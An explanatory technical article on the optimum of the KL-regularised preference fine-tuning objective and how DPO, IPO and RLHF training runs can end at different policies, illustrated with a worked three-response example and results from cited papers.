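# The optimum of an alignment fine-tuning objective and the model that training reaches

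## The objective, its optimum and the training run

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the text that might follow a prompt. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on smaller and more selective data, so that it follows instructions and gives responses that people prefer. Much of this fine-tuning uses a mathematical objective that rewards high-scoring responses and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The objective has an exact solution, a one-line formula for the ideal model, but nobody computes it for a real language model. Developers instead run an optimisation algorithm for a limited number of steps and use the resulting model, so a proof about the ideal model does not automatically hold for the model in use.

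The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that this network scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves and needs no second network. Both methods are now one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places them between instruction tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

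### Comparisons and rewards

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, written π. It defines a probability distribution over responses, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y. The reference model, π_ref, is the fixed model from which fine-tuning starts, and it has usually already been instruction-tuned.

The data are comparisons because, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out, a rater who could not say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 can often say which of two is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

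σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred with probability one half, and a large gap in reward makes the choice nearly certain. No set of scores fits if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In that case, some methods target the equilibrium of a game between policies instead.

A reward model is a network that estimates r. It is trained by minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l the one they rejected. The loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves it unchanged, and the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. The model's output is a proxy reward, a score that fine-tuning maximises but that may not match what people want outside the responses they compared.

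Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference model, from which training starts, gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it produces the worst response most often and the best one rarely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators prefer C to A 88% of the time, and they prefer both B to A and C to B 73% of the time.

### The objective and its exact solution

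Maximising reward alone would put all the probability on C. With a real reward model that is risky, because a response can score highly through an error in the reward model, and errors are likeliest on text unlike anything the annotators saw. The objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the reference model, and the penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

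The sum runs over all responses and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it depends on their order. The full objective is

J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from π and the coefficient β sets the price of moving. For the reference model itself the penalty is zero, so in the example J(π_ref) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. A policy that always answers C earns a reward of 2 but has a divergence of log 10, about 2.30. At β = 1 its score is −0.30, worse than that of a model that never trained.

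The best policy lies in between, and a few lines of algebra find it. Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation for the DPO setting, crediting the result to earlier work, and Lambert goes through it line by line. Take one prompt. Both terms of J are averages over responses from π, so they combine into

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Take out a factor of −β and write r(y)/β as the logarithm of its own exponential:

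J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantity in square brackets does not sum to one. Call its sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Putting π* into the formula leaves a correction of β log Z, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

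The term β log Z does not depend on π. The other term is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum.

In the example, the bracketed weights are 0.6, 0.3e ≈ 0.815 and 0.1e² ≈ 0.739. They sum to Z ≈ 2.154, so the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. C's probability has more than tripled, but B is still slightly more likely because the reference model made it three times as likely as C. At β = 10 the optimum is 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12, close to the reference probabilities. At β = 0.1, C's probability is more than 99.9%.

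*EXACT* (2026) and Zhao both use a different proof, which shows why the optimum lies there. It sets the derivative of J to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to one. At the optimum, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the reward of a response minus its own share of the penalty, must then be the same for every response. In the example it is 0.77 for all three, so moving a little probability from one to another gains nothing. The proof in *EXACT* adds that J is strictly concave in the probabilities, so it has no other local maximum. However, training changes the probabilities only through the network's weights, and J may not be concave in the weights.

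Under the formula, any response that has zero probability in the reference model also has zero probability at the optimum. Language models seldom give an exact zero, but Zhao notes that the probability of a long response can be extremely small, and multiplying it by exp(r/β) may leave it negligible. The formula also holds only for a fixed β. Engineers often adjust β during a run to keep the KL divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes, and each adjustment moves the optimum.

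### The shortfall as a distance

The last line of the derivation gives more than the location of the peak. Since J(π*) = β log Z, subtracting gives

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*).

A policy's score falls short of the best possible score by exactly β times the policy's KL divergence from the optimum. In the example, J(π*) = log 2.154 ≈ 0.77 and J(π_ref) = 0.5, so the starting shortfall is about 0.27, and computing KL(π_ref‖π*) directly gives the same number. With many prompts, both sides of the identity become averages over prompts. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) prove this as the first lemma in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, and Tomihari and Sato (2026) use the same identity in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* to turn a reinforcement-learning problem into one of imitating a known distribution.

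The identity makes it possible to rank trained models by their distance from π* without computing π* or Z. Computing Z exactly is impractical for a real model because it is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^470 responses of a hundred tokens. But Z is the same for every policy, so it cancels when two are compared, and the policy with the higher J is closer to π*. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends reward minus penalty as a measure of training methods for this reason. Finding the absolute distance still requires an estimate of Z.

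The divergence is the shortfall divided by β, so when β is small, a run can score close to the optimum while its policy is still far from it. At β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.1 corresponds to a divergence of 1, almost four times the example's starting distance. The objective also penalizes a policy fairly lightly for losing a good response altogether. A policy that never answers C but keeps A and B in their optimal proportions has a shortfall of 0.42, although its divergence in the other direction, KL(π*‖π), is infinite.

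### From the optimum to the DPO loss

RLHF approaches the optimum by trial and error, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores each by the reward model's output minus the penalty, and raises the probability of those that scored higher than expected. DPO uses the formula for π* to train the policy without sampling responses from it or using a reward model.

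Take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is out of reach, but it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. In that difference Z(x) cancels, leaving β times the margin of π*. For any policy the margin is

Δ = log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) − log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)),

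which measures how much more that policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer y_w with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the margin of the optimum. DPO puts the policy in training in the place of π* and makes the observed choices as likely as possible, so its loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ(βΔ).

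In the example, the margin of C over A starts at 0, as every margin does, and equals 2 at the optimum. Each comparison pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, with a weight proportional to σ(−βΔ), which shrinks as the chosen response's margin over the rejected one grows. At a margin of 2, the 88% of comparisons that C wins each push the margin up with a weight of 0.12, and the 12% that A wins each push it down with a weight of 0.88. The total pushes cancel, so the margin has no tendency to move.

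Rafailov and colleagues describe a DPO-trained model as the optimal policy for an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). Any policy that gives every response some probability is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, at the first step of training as much as at the last. Being optimal in this sense therefore doesn't show that the implicit reward agrees with the one behind the annotators' choices, which depends on the data, the network and the training run.

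### What a training run does

A network has billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Gradient descent computes, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this on a fresh batch of data. To maximise J, one uses −J as the loss. The learning rate sets the size of each step. Steps overshoot if the rate is too large, and a small rate moves the weights less far in a run of fixed length. Early stopping means ending the run before the loss has reached its minimum, deliberately or because the data or the budget ran out.

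The path training takes to the optimum also matters. Suppose each of the three responses in the example has one adjustable number, its logit, and training follows the gradient of J upward from the reference model with a learning rate of 1. Each step then changes a response's logit by its probability times its advantage over the average. On the first step, the logits of B and C change by the same amount, because C has three times B's advantage but only a third of its probability. After three steps, the three probabilities are 0.38, 0.44 and 0.18. B is already above its final value of 0.38, while C is barely halfway to its own, so a developer who stops there has a model that is not the optimum for any β. Further steps bring B back down and C up.

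Sometimes many settings of the weights fit the objective equally well, and the algorithm determines which one training reaches. For example, if gradient descent is used to find two numbers that add up to 2, starting from 0 and 0, it ends at 1 and 1, though 5 and −3 would also work. This tendency to end at one particular solution is the optimiser's implicit bias. Han and colleagues note that the DPO loss of a neural network can have several minimisers, so which one a run approaches may depend on the optimiser and the starting point.

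### Four meanings of "the solution"

Papers on preference training use "the solution" or "the optimal policy" for at least four different things. The example can hold all of them.

| Policy in the example | A | B | C | Shortfall in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Optimum over all policies | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Best policy if the ratio of A to B cannot change | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
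| DPO minimiser, B and C each win 7 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| DPO minimiser, B and C each win 9 of 10 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Reached after three gradient steps on J | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

**The optimum over all policies** is π*. The derivation assumes that every probability can vary freely, and Rafailov and colleagues state this assumption when they say their proof is for a "general non-parametric policy class".

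**The best policy a network can represent** is the one with the highest J among the policies that some setting of its weights can produce. Suppose a crude network can raise or lower the probability of C but always keeps A twice as likely as B. Its best policy scores 0.08 lower on J than π*, and neither more data nor longer training will close that gap, because no setting of the weights does better.

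For such a network, RLHF and DPO can produce different policies. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. When the reward model can express the true reward but the policy cannot express π*, RLHF still finds the best policy in the class and DPO may miss it. When the policy can express π* but the reward model cannot express the true reward, DPO finds π* and RLHF may not. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, explain why DPO can miss the best policy. Minimising its loss finds the representable reward that best matches the annotators' choices, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it appears in the dataset. In the crude network, endless comparisons of C with A would take C to 0.45, and endless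 comparisons of C with B would take it to 0.23, while the best value is 0.37. Gopalan and colleagues construct a worse case, also with three responses. Their policy has one parameter, which can make the middling response more likely only by making the best one less likely. If most comparisons set the middling response against the worst, DPO makes the middling one more likely, and the average reward drops below that of the untrained model, even with unlimited, error-free data.

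**The minimiser of the loss on a finite dataset** differs by chance from the minimiser on unlimited data. Suppose annotators compare B with A ten times and C with B ten times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better response is expected to win about 7.3 times in each set. If it wins seven times in both sets, the exact DPO minimiser is almost perfect. If it wins nine times in both, which happens about one time in forty, the exact minimiser has a shortfall of 0.32 and is worse than the reference model. Han and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n comparisons, provided that the network can represent π*, the comparisons cover enough of the differences between responses, the minimiser is unique and training finds it exactly. How fast it shrinks can also depend on the method. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d features affect the reward.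 DPO's error is at least of order d/n, whereas a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reach an error of roughly (k log d)/n.

**The reached policy** is the policy a training run ends with. Its optimisation gap is the difference between its loss and the lowest loss the same network could reach on the same data. Its shortfall in J also includes the effects of the network's limits and of chance in the data, so a policy with a larger optimisation gap can have a smaller shortfall. On the unlucky dataset above, for example, a run that stopped early could have a large optimisation gap and still be closer to π* than the exact minimiser.

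Lambert writes that DPO takes gradient steps directly towards the optimal solution. This is a fair description of what the loss is designed to reach, but it doesn't specify where a training run ends. Lambert also writes that DPO became popular only after practitioners found that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Rafailov and colleagues used a default of one millionth. If every run reached the optimum, the learning rate would affect little besides training time.

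The DPO paper gives evidence that methods with the same objective can reach different results. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They did 22 runs with different methods and penalty settings, and recorded the reward and the KL divergence from the reference model every hundred steps. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Because PPO had the exact reward and the same network in that comparison, its deficit must have come from the optimisation. One small task and two PPO implementations are too little evidence to show which method optimises better in general, and Lambert reports that later comparisons, which judged the quality of the trained models, found that reinforcement learning did slightly better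 than DPO.

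## What the preference loss leaves undetermined

The case for replacing RLHF with DPO rests on a theorem that the two methods have the same optimum. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If a reward function minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on a set of comparisons over all possible reward functions, the policy that maximises J for that reward also minimises the DPO loss on the same comparisons. This holds even if the annotators' choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The proof, which *RLHF and IIA* (2023) also gives, uses the fact that a policy's DPO loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss of its implicit reward. If another policy had a lower DPO loss than the RLHF optimum, its implicit reward would have a lower Bradley–Terry loss than the minimiser, which is impossible.

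The theorem does not determine which policy DPO training returns. With ordinary preference data, the loss often has no minimiser. When minimisers exist, there may be infinitely many, and a network may be unable to represent the one that is optimal under the RLHF objective.

### Comparisons with one recorded winner

In the earlier example, 73% of annotators prefer response C to response B. If a developer collected judgements from thousands of annotators and set β = 1, the DPO loss for this pair would be lowest at a margin of 1, the margin of π*. But Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that preference datasets often hold only one judgement per pair. If that judgement favours C, the loss for the pair is −log σ(βΔ), which falls towards zero as the margin Δ grows but never reaches it. For any policy, there is therefore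 another with a larger margin and a lower loss.

Azar and colleagues point out that, under the Bradley–Terry model, one response wins with probability 1 only if the gap between the two rewards is infinite. The formula for π* then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of β. The data can suggest an infinite gap even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response, three randomly chosen annotators will all pick it about half the time, and the data will then look exactly as they would if everyone preferred it.

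The coefficient β still affects the margin needed to reach a given loss. At β = 1, a loss of 0.01 requires a margin of 4.6. At β = 0.1, it requires a margin of 46, which multiplies the ratio of C to B by about 10^20. At both settings, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but cannot change which solution is approached.

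Their proof assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so if annotators made opposite choices on two nearly identical prompts, the best fit might be a compromise with a finite margin. Fisch and colleagues reply that such compromises should be uncommon because language models have billions of parameters, far more than the number of comparisons in their datasets.

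Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three responses, comparing each pair once. The first response beat both others, and the second beat the third. The policy had one logit per response, and they trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. DPO drove the probability of the first response to 1 at every value of β they tried.

The rewards from an unrestricted reward model would go to infinity on the same data, so in principle RLHF has the same problem. In practice, developers regularise reward models, which then underfit. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps an RLHF policy close to its reference, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the point that DPO removes a source of regularisation by removing the reward model. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online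 Data* that if the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF optimum from the reference model is at most 2R/β. No policy's average reward can exceed the reference model's by more than 2R, so a policy with a KL penalty larger than 2R would score worse on the RLHF objective than the reference model.

The best defence of DPO here is that training always stops after finitely many steps. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit the margins. The stopping time, rather than β, then controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, and the formula for π* no longer describes the result.

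### A finite target

Azar and colleagues propose a different objective, identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the reward of a response with the probability that the response beats a random draw from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. That probability lies between 0 and 1, so the optimum can change the ratio of two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/β), however one-sided the preferences are. For a dataset of recorded winners the loss becomes, up to constants,

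(Δ − 1/(2β))².

The half comes from the case of two equally common responses where one always beats the other. Against a random draw, the winner ties with itself half the time and beats the loser the other half, so its win rate is three quarters. The loser's is one quarter, which makes the difference one half. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, IPO raises the winner's probability to 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO raises it to 100% at all three values.

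IPO's optimum is generally a different policy from π*. With 73% of annotators preferring C to B and β = 1, the IPO loss for that pair alone is lowest at a margin of 0.23, while the DPO loss is lowest at 1. The two methods can also rank different responses first. Azar and colleagues constructed an example with four responses and partly circular preferences among them. At β = 0.1, DPO picked a response that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. IPO picked a response that beats all three rivals 75% of the time.

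*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO's finite target is the same for every pair, so a near tie and an obvious mistake are both trained towards a margin of 1/(2β). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the target is an offset from the reference model's ratio, and that the offset may be too small to correct a wrong ranking. This happens in the example. At β = 1 the target margin for C over B is 0.5, which raises C from a third of B's probability to 55% of it. The IPO loss is then exactly zero, but the policy still produces B more often than C.

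Fisch and colleagues keep the finite target but let it vary from pair to pair. They first train a reward model, then fit the policy's margin on each pair to the difference between the two reward scores, divided by β. They prove that minimising this loss gives the exact optimum for that reward model if the training pairs include every possible pair of responses. This condition is needed for a reason unrelated to infinite margins, and no dataset comes close to meeting it.

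### Responses that nobody compared

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for the two responses in each pair. Suppose annotators compare C with B ten times, C wins nine, and no one compares A with either. At β = 1, the loss is lowest when C is three times as likely as B. The following two policies both satisfy this exactly.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | Shortfall in J |
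|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| One minimiser | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Another minimiser | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.08 |

Both policies have the same loss on every comparison of C with B. In one, the probability of C, the response that annotators preferred, rises from 0.10 to 0.30. In the other, it falls to 0.03, and the policy gives A, the worst response, 96% of the time. Infinitely many other policies also have this loss, because A can take any probability below 1 as long as B and C divide the rest in the same proportion.

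The IPO loss can also have more than one minimiser. Azar and colleagues prove that the minimiser is unique when the compared responses include everything the reference model can produce, and they give a three-response example in which this condition fails and the minimiser is not unique. When each pair has only one recorded winner, the loss constrains the policy even less. Fisch and colleagues show that a policy can approach the lowest possible DPO loss by driving the probabilities of the rejected responses to zero while giving each chosen response some positive probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can then go to text that appears nowhere in the dataset.

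The penalty in J was supposed to prevent this. It is a sum over all responses, so a policy that moves A from 0.60 to 0.96 is penalized. The DPO loss was derived from J, but the reference model appears in it only through the ratios of compared pairs. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that neither DPO nor IPO handles the KL term properly when the compared responses and the reference model's responses are different sets.

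Song and colleagues state a condition that removes the freedom. Let μ be the distribution that the compared responses come from. Global coverage requires a finite constant K such that

π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ≤ K

for every prompt, every response and every policy π that training could return. If annotators compare only B and C, then μ(A) = 0 and no such K exists. If the compared responses come from the reference model, K = 10 is enough, because the rarest response has probability 0.1. Comparisons with A now enter the data and expose the bad policy. Its implicit rewards predict that A beats B 98% of the time, when in fact annotators prefer B 73% of the time.

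Song and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient and, in a worst-case sense, necessary. When it holds, and the DPO policy's implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε on responses from the reference model, the shortfall in J is at most proportional to K√ε. To show necessity, they take a reference model that never produces the third of three responses. They then construct a policy whose implicit reward is accurate to within ε on the other two, but which gives the third a small probability. This policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, so J is minus infinity. Unlike earlier counterexamples, this one does not require arbitrarily large reward errors.

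Because the reward is bounded by R, the optimum of RLHF lies within a divergence of 2R/β from the reference model, so RLHF requires the ratio to be bounded only for policies within that divergence. Song and colleagues caution that the ratio can be very large even for these policies, since a policy with a small divergence can still have an enormous ratio on a rare response.

A reference language model gives almost every response some probability, so global coverage holds with a finite K. But there are about 10^470 possible responses of a hundred tokens, so at least one has a reference probability below 10^−470. If the policy could be any distribution, K would be larger than 10^470 and the guarantee would be useless.

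Song and colleagues restore the missing penalty by adding a KL term to the DPO loss. They estimate it on responses sampled from the current policy, which need no labels. In the example, a very small weight on this term would select one minimiser from the infinite family, about (0.72, 0.07, 0.21), and rule out the policy with A at 0.96. But the term provides no evidence that A is a bad response, since nobody compared it, and A ends up more probable than it started. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, adding the term cut the divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44% to 50%.

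### What shared weights settle

A better defence of DPO is that a network computes the probabilities of A, B and C from the same weights. Training on one pair therefore changes the probabilities of other responses too, and the network may generalise correctly to responses that no annotator saw. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses that have two features each, with the middle response's features being the average of the other two's. The logit of a response is a weighted sum of its features. If all three start equally likely and training makes the first twice as likely as the middle one, it must also make the middle one twice as likely as the last. When the true rewards follow the same pattern, comparing two of the responses is enough to rank all three.

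When they do not, the shared weights still determine an answer, but it can be wrong, as with the crude network described earlier that always keeps A twice as likely as B.

Gopalan and colleagues represent the true rewards of all m responses as a point in m-dimensional space. A policy with d weights can produce only a d-dimensional surface of implicit rewards, and for a language model d is vastly smaller than m. If the true point lies on the surface (up to a constant for each prompt), exact minimisation of the DPO loss on unlimited data returns π*. If it lies off the surface, DPO and RLHF approximate it with different points on the surface. DPO weights each pair by how often it appears in the dataset, while RLHF with the true reward minimises KL(π‖π*), which weights each response by how often the policy produces it. Changing the mix of comparisons therefore moves the DPO optimum but not that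 RLHF optimum.

The example in which DPO lowers the average reward has three responses. The middling, best and worst have rewards 1, 2 and 0, and their probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the middling response and the worst. To match their reward gap of 1, DPO sets βθ = 1. At β = 10, this gives θ = 0.1 and an average reward of 0.97. RLHF with the true reward moves θ in the opposite direction, to about −0.05, which gives an average reward of 1.02. If nearly all comparisons had been between the best response and the middling one, DPO would also have moved θ to −0.05.

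The general analysis assumes unlimited data, Bradley–Terry annotators, exact minimisation, and a β large enough to keep the policy near its starting point, where the surface is almost flat. The example does not need a large β, since the same comparisons lower the average reward to 0.85 at β = 1. In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk on this work, Gopalan adds that there is in general no way to predict whether a given dataset will produce a good or bad outcome.

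DPO fails in this example even though the coverage condition of Song and colleagues holds. The reference model is uniform, so K = 3 satisfies the condition. The failure is consistent with their theorem because their bound also contains ε, the error of the implicit reward, which is large for a policy that cannot express the true reward, however much data it is trained on.

The strongest defence of DPO is that the comparison gives RLHF a perfect reward. Suppose instead that the reward model has the same limitation as the policy, and can only give the middling, best and worst responses rewards of t, −t and 0 respectively. Training it on the same comparisons would give t = 1. RLHF would then maximise the wrong reward and end at exactly the policy that DPO found. Shi and colleagues prove that this holds generally. The table compares this case with the ones described earlier, all with unlimited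 data and exact optimisation.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express π\*** | Both methods reach π* | DPO reaches π*; RLHF may not |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may not | Equal if both have the same limits; otherwise either can win |

Shi and colleagues think that the policy is usually more limited than the reward model. A policy chooses one token at a time, so to represent π* it has to encode, at each token, how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference model is to produce them. That function is more complicated than the reward, which only scores a finished response. They checked the table with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using an existing classifier as the true reward and a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. RLHF did better when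 they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model. The results confirm that the theory describes real training when the experimenter imposes the limitation, but they don't show which limitation a large model has.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) give a more general argument for DPO in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. They assume that the reward model and the policy's logits are both linear in some features of the response, but that the true reward is not. RLHF then has a constant error that more data cannot remove. DPO has an extra error of β KL(π‖π*), where π is the best policy of the permitted form, and they argue that a suitable choice of β can make this error small. However, the extra error is the shortfall in J of the best available policy, and lowering β need not remove it.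 If the middle response in the example with averaged features is the best one, no weights can raise its probability above one third, so a shortfall remains at every β.

There is some evidence that misspecification matters in larger models. Gopalan and colleagues modified DPO by giving each training response an extra adjustable number, which can absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after the modified method. But the extra numbers also make it easier to fit the data without changing the policy, so they could have raised accuracy for reasons unrelated to the theory.

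### A disputed condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the shared optimum depends on something else, the quality of the reference model. They assume Bradley–Terry annotators, a policy that can be any distribution, and pairs in which the recorded winner has the higher reward. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives

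log(π*(y_w)/π*(y_l)) = log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) + (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β.

If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, the right-hand side is negative and π* also favours that response. Yang and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the right-hand side is positive for every pair in the dataset. They argue that where it is negative, DPO can lower its loss while the policy still favours the rejected response.

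The running example violates their condition. For C over B at β = 1, the right-hand side is −1.10 + 1 = −0.10, and π* makes B slightly more likely than C. But with unlimited comparisons of all three responses, the DPO minimiser is exactly π*. The derivation of DPO uses only the difference between the policy's log-ratio and the reference model's, not the sign of the policy's own log-ratio. The theorem of Azar and colleagues also has no condition on how the reference model ranks the responses. If equivalence means having the same optimum, then the "only if" half of the 2026 theorem is wrong. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF would also prefer the rejected response in these cases, and call this the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty.

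A low DPO loss, or even an exact optimum, does not guarantee that a policy ranks responses as the annotators did. DPO and RLHF can also give different rankings when the policy initially favors response B over response C but C is the only recorded winner. DPO's loss keeps falling as C's margin over B grows, even after C overtakes B, while RLHF with a bounded reward stops at a finite margin and may leave B ahead.

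Yang and colleagues add that DPO may get stuck before C overtakes B, because its gradient weakens as the margin grows. But the weight σ(−βΔ) starts at one half for every pair, however badly the reference model ranks the two responses, and in the example it is still one quarter when C catches up with B. The weight at that point is tiny only if the reference model's log-ratio, multiplied by β, is large and negative. The weakening gradient may therefore slow progress in a run of limited length, but it does not change where the loss is lowest.

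Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds a term to J that favours policies which rank the chosen response above the rejected one. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with it and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of conversational ability. The new method scored 26.6%, DPO 25.1% and IPO 20.4%. Because the added term changes the objective, the small gain over DPO is not evidence that DPO and RLHF have different optima. IPO scored lowest even though it was the one designed specifically to avoid infinite margins, so a well-behaved loss does not guarantee a higher win rate.

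## Which solution gradient descent picks when many fit the data

When each comparison has one recorded winner, many policies can bring the DPO loss close to zero, with margins that grow without limit. The policy that a run moves towards depends on the optimiser. The clearest proof of how this works is for the linear classifier, a much simpler model.

### The maximum-margin direction

A linear classifier gives an example with features x the score w·x, the sum of the features, each multiplied by an adjustable weight in w. Suppose every example should get a positive score. The data are separable if some w achieves this. The logistic loss for an example is log(1 + e^(−w·x)), which is the DPO loss with w·x in place of βΔ. If w gets every example right, doubling w lowers the loss, so gradient descent keeps making the weights larger.

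The direction of the weights does converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that for any separable dataset and any sufficiently small learning rate, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) grows far more slowly than log t. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every example a score of at least 1. It points in the maximum-margin direction: among weight vectors of equal length, the one pointing this way does best on its worst example. The starting weights have no effect on the limit.

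The proof depends on how the gradient changes as the scores rise. Each example pulls w towards its own features with a strength of roughly e^(−w·x), so an example with a score of 10 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with a score of 20. The examples with the lowest scores, called support vectors, therefore eventually supply almost all of the movement, and w becomes a weighted sum of them.

The direction converges very slowly. Its error falls only in proportion to 1/log t, while the loss falls in proportion to 1/t. Halving the error that remains after a thousand steps takes about a million steps. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that larger steps, chosen to compensate for the vanishing gradients, improve the rate to (log t)/√t for a closely related loss.

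Soudry and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a deep image classifier, which their main theorem does not cover. Between the 50th and 4,000th passes through the data, the classifier's error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, and most of the later improvement came when it was already making almost no errors on the training images. Over the same period, its loss on the held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because larger weights also made it more confident in its mistakes.

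### Carrying the result to DPO

A language model's log-probabilities are not linear in its weights, but for small changes they are approximately linear. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, use this approximation to apply the theorem to DPO. They give each comparison i a feature vector

Φᵢ = β(∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights θ, taken at their starting values θ₀. Each entry of Φᵢ measures how fast βΔ would rise if one weight increased. For small changes,

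βΔᵢ ≈ Φᵢ·(θ − θ₀),

so DPO becomes logistic regression with the vectors Φᵢ as its examples. If some change in the weights gives every comparison a positive margin, and the features keep their starting values throughout, then the direction of the change converges to the maximum-margin one. Separability is the easier condition to accept. It holds whenever the feature vectors are linearly independent, which is plausible with billions of weights and some thousands of comparisons, though it fails if the same pair appears twice with opposite winners.

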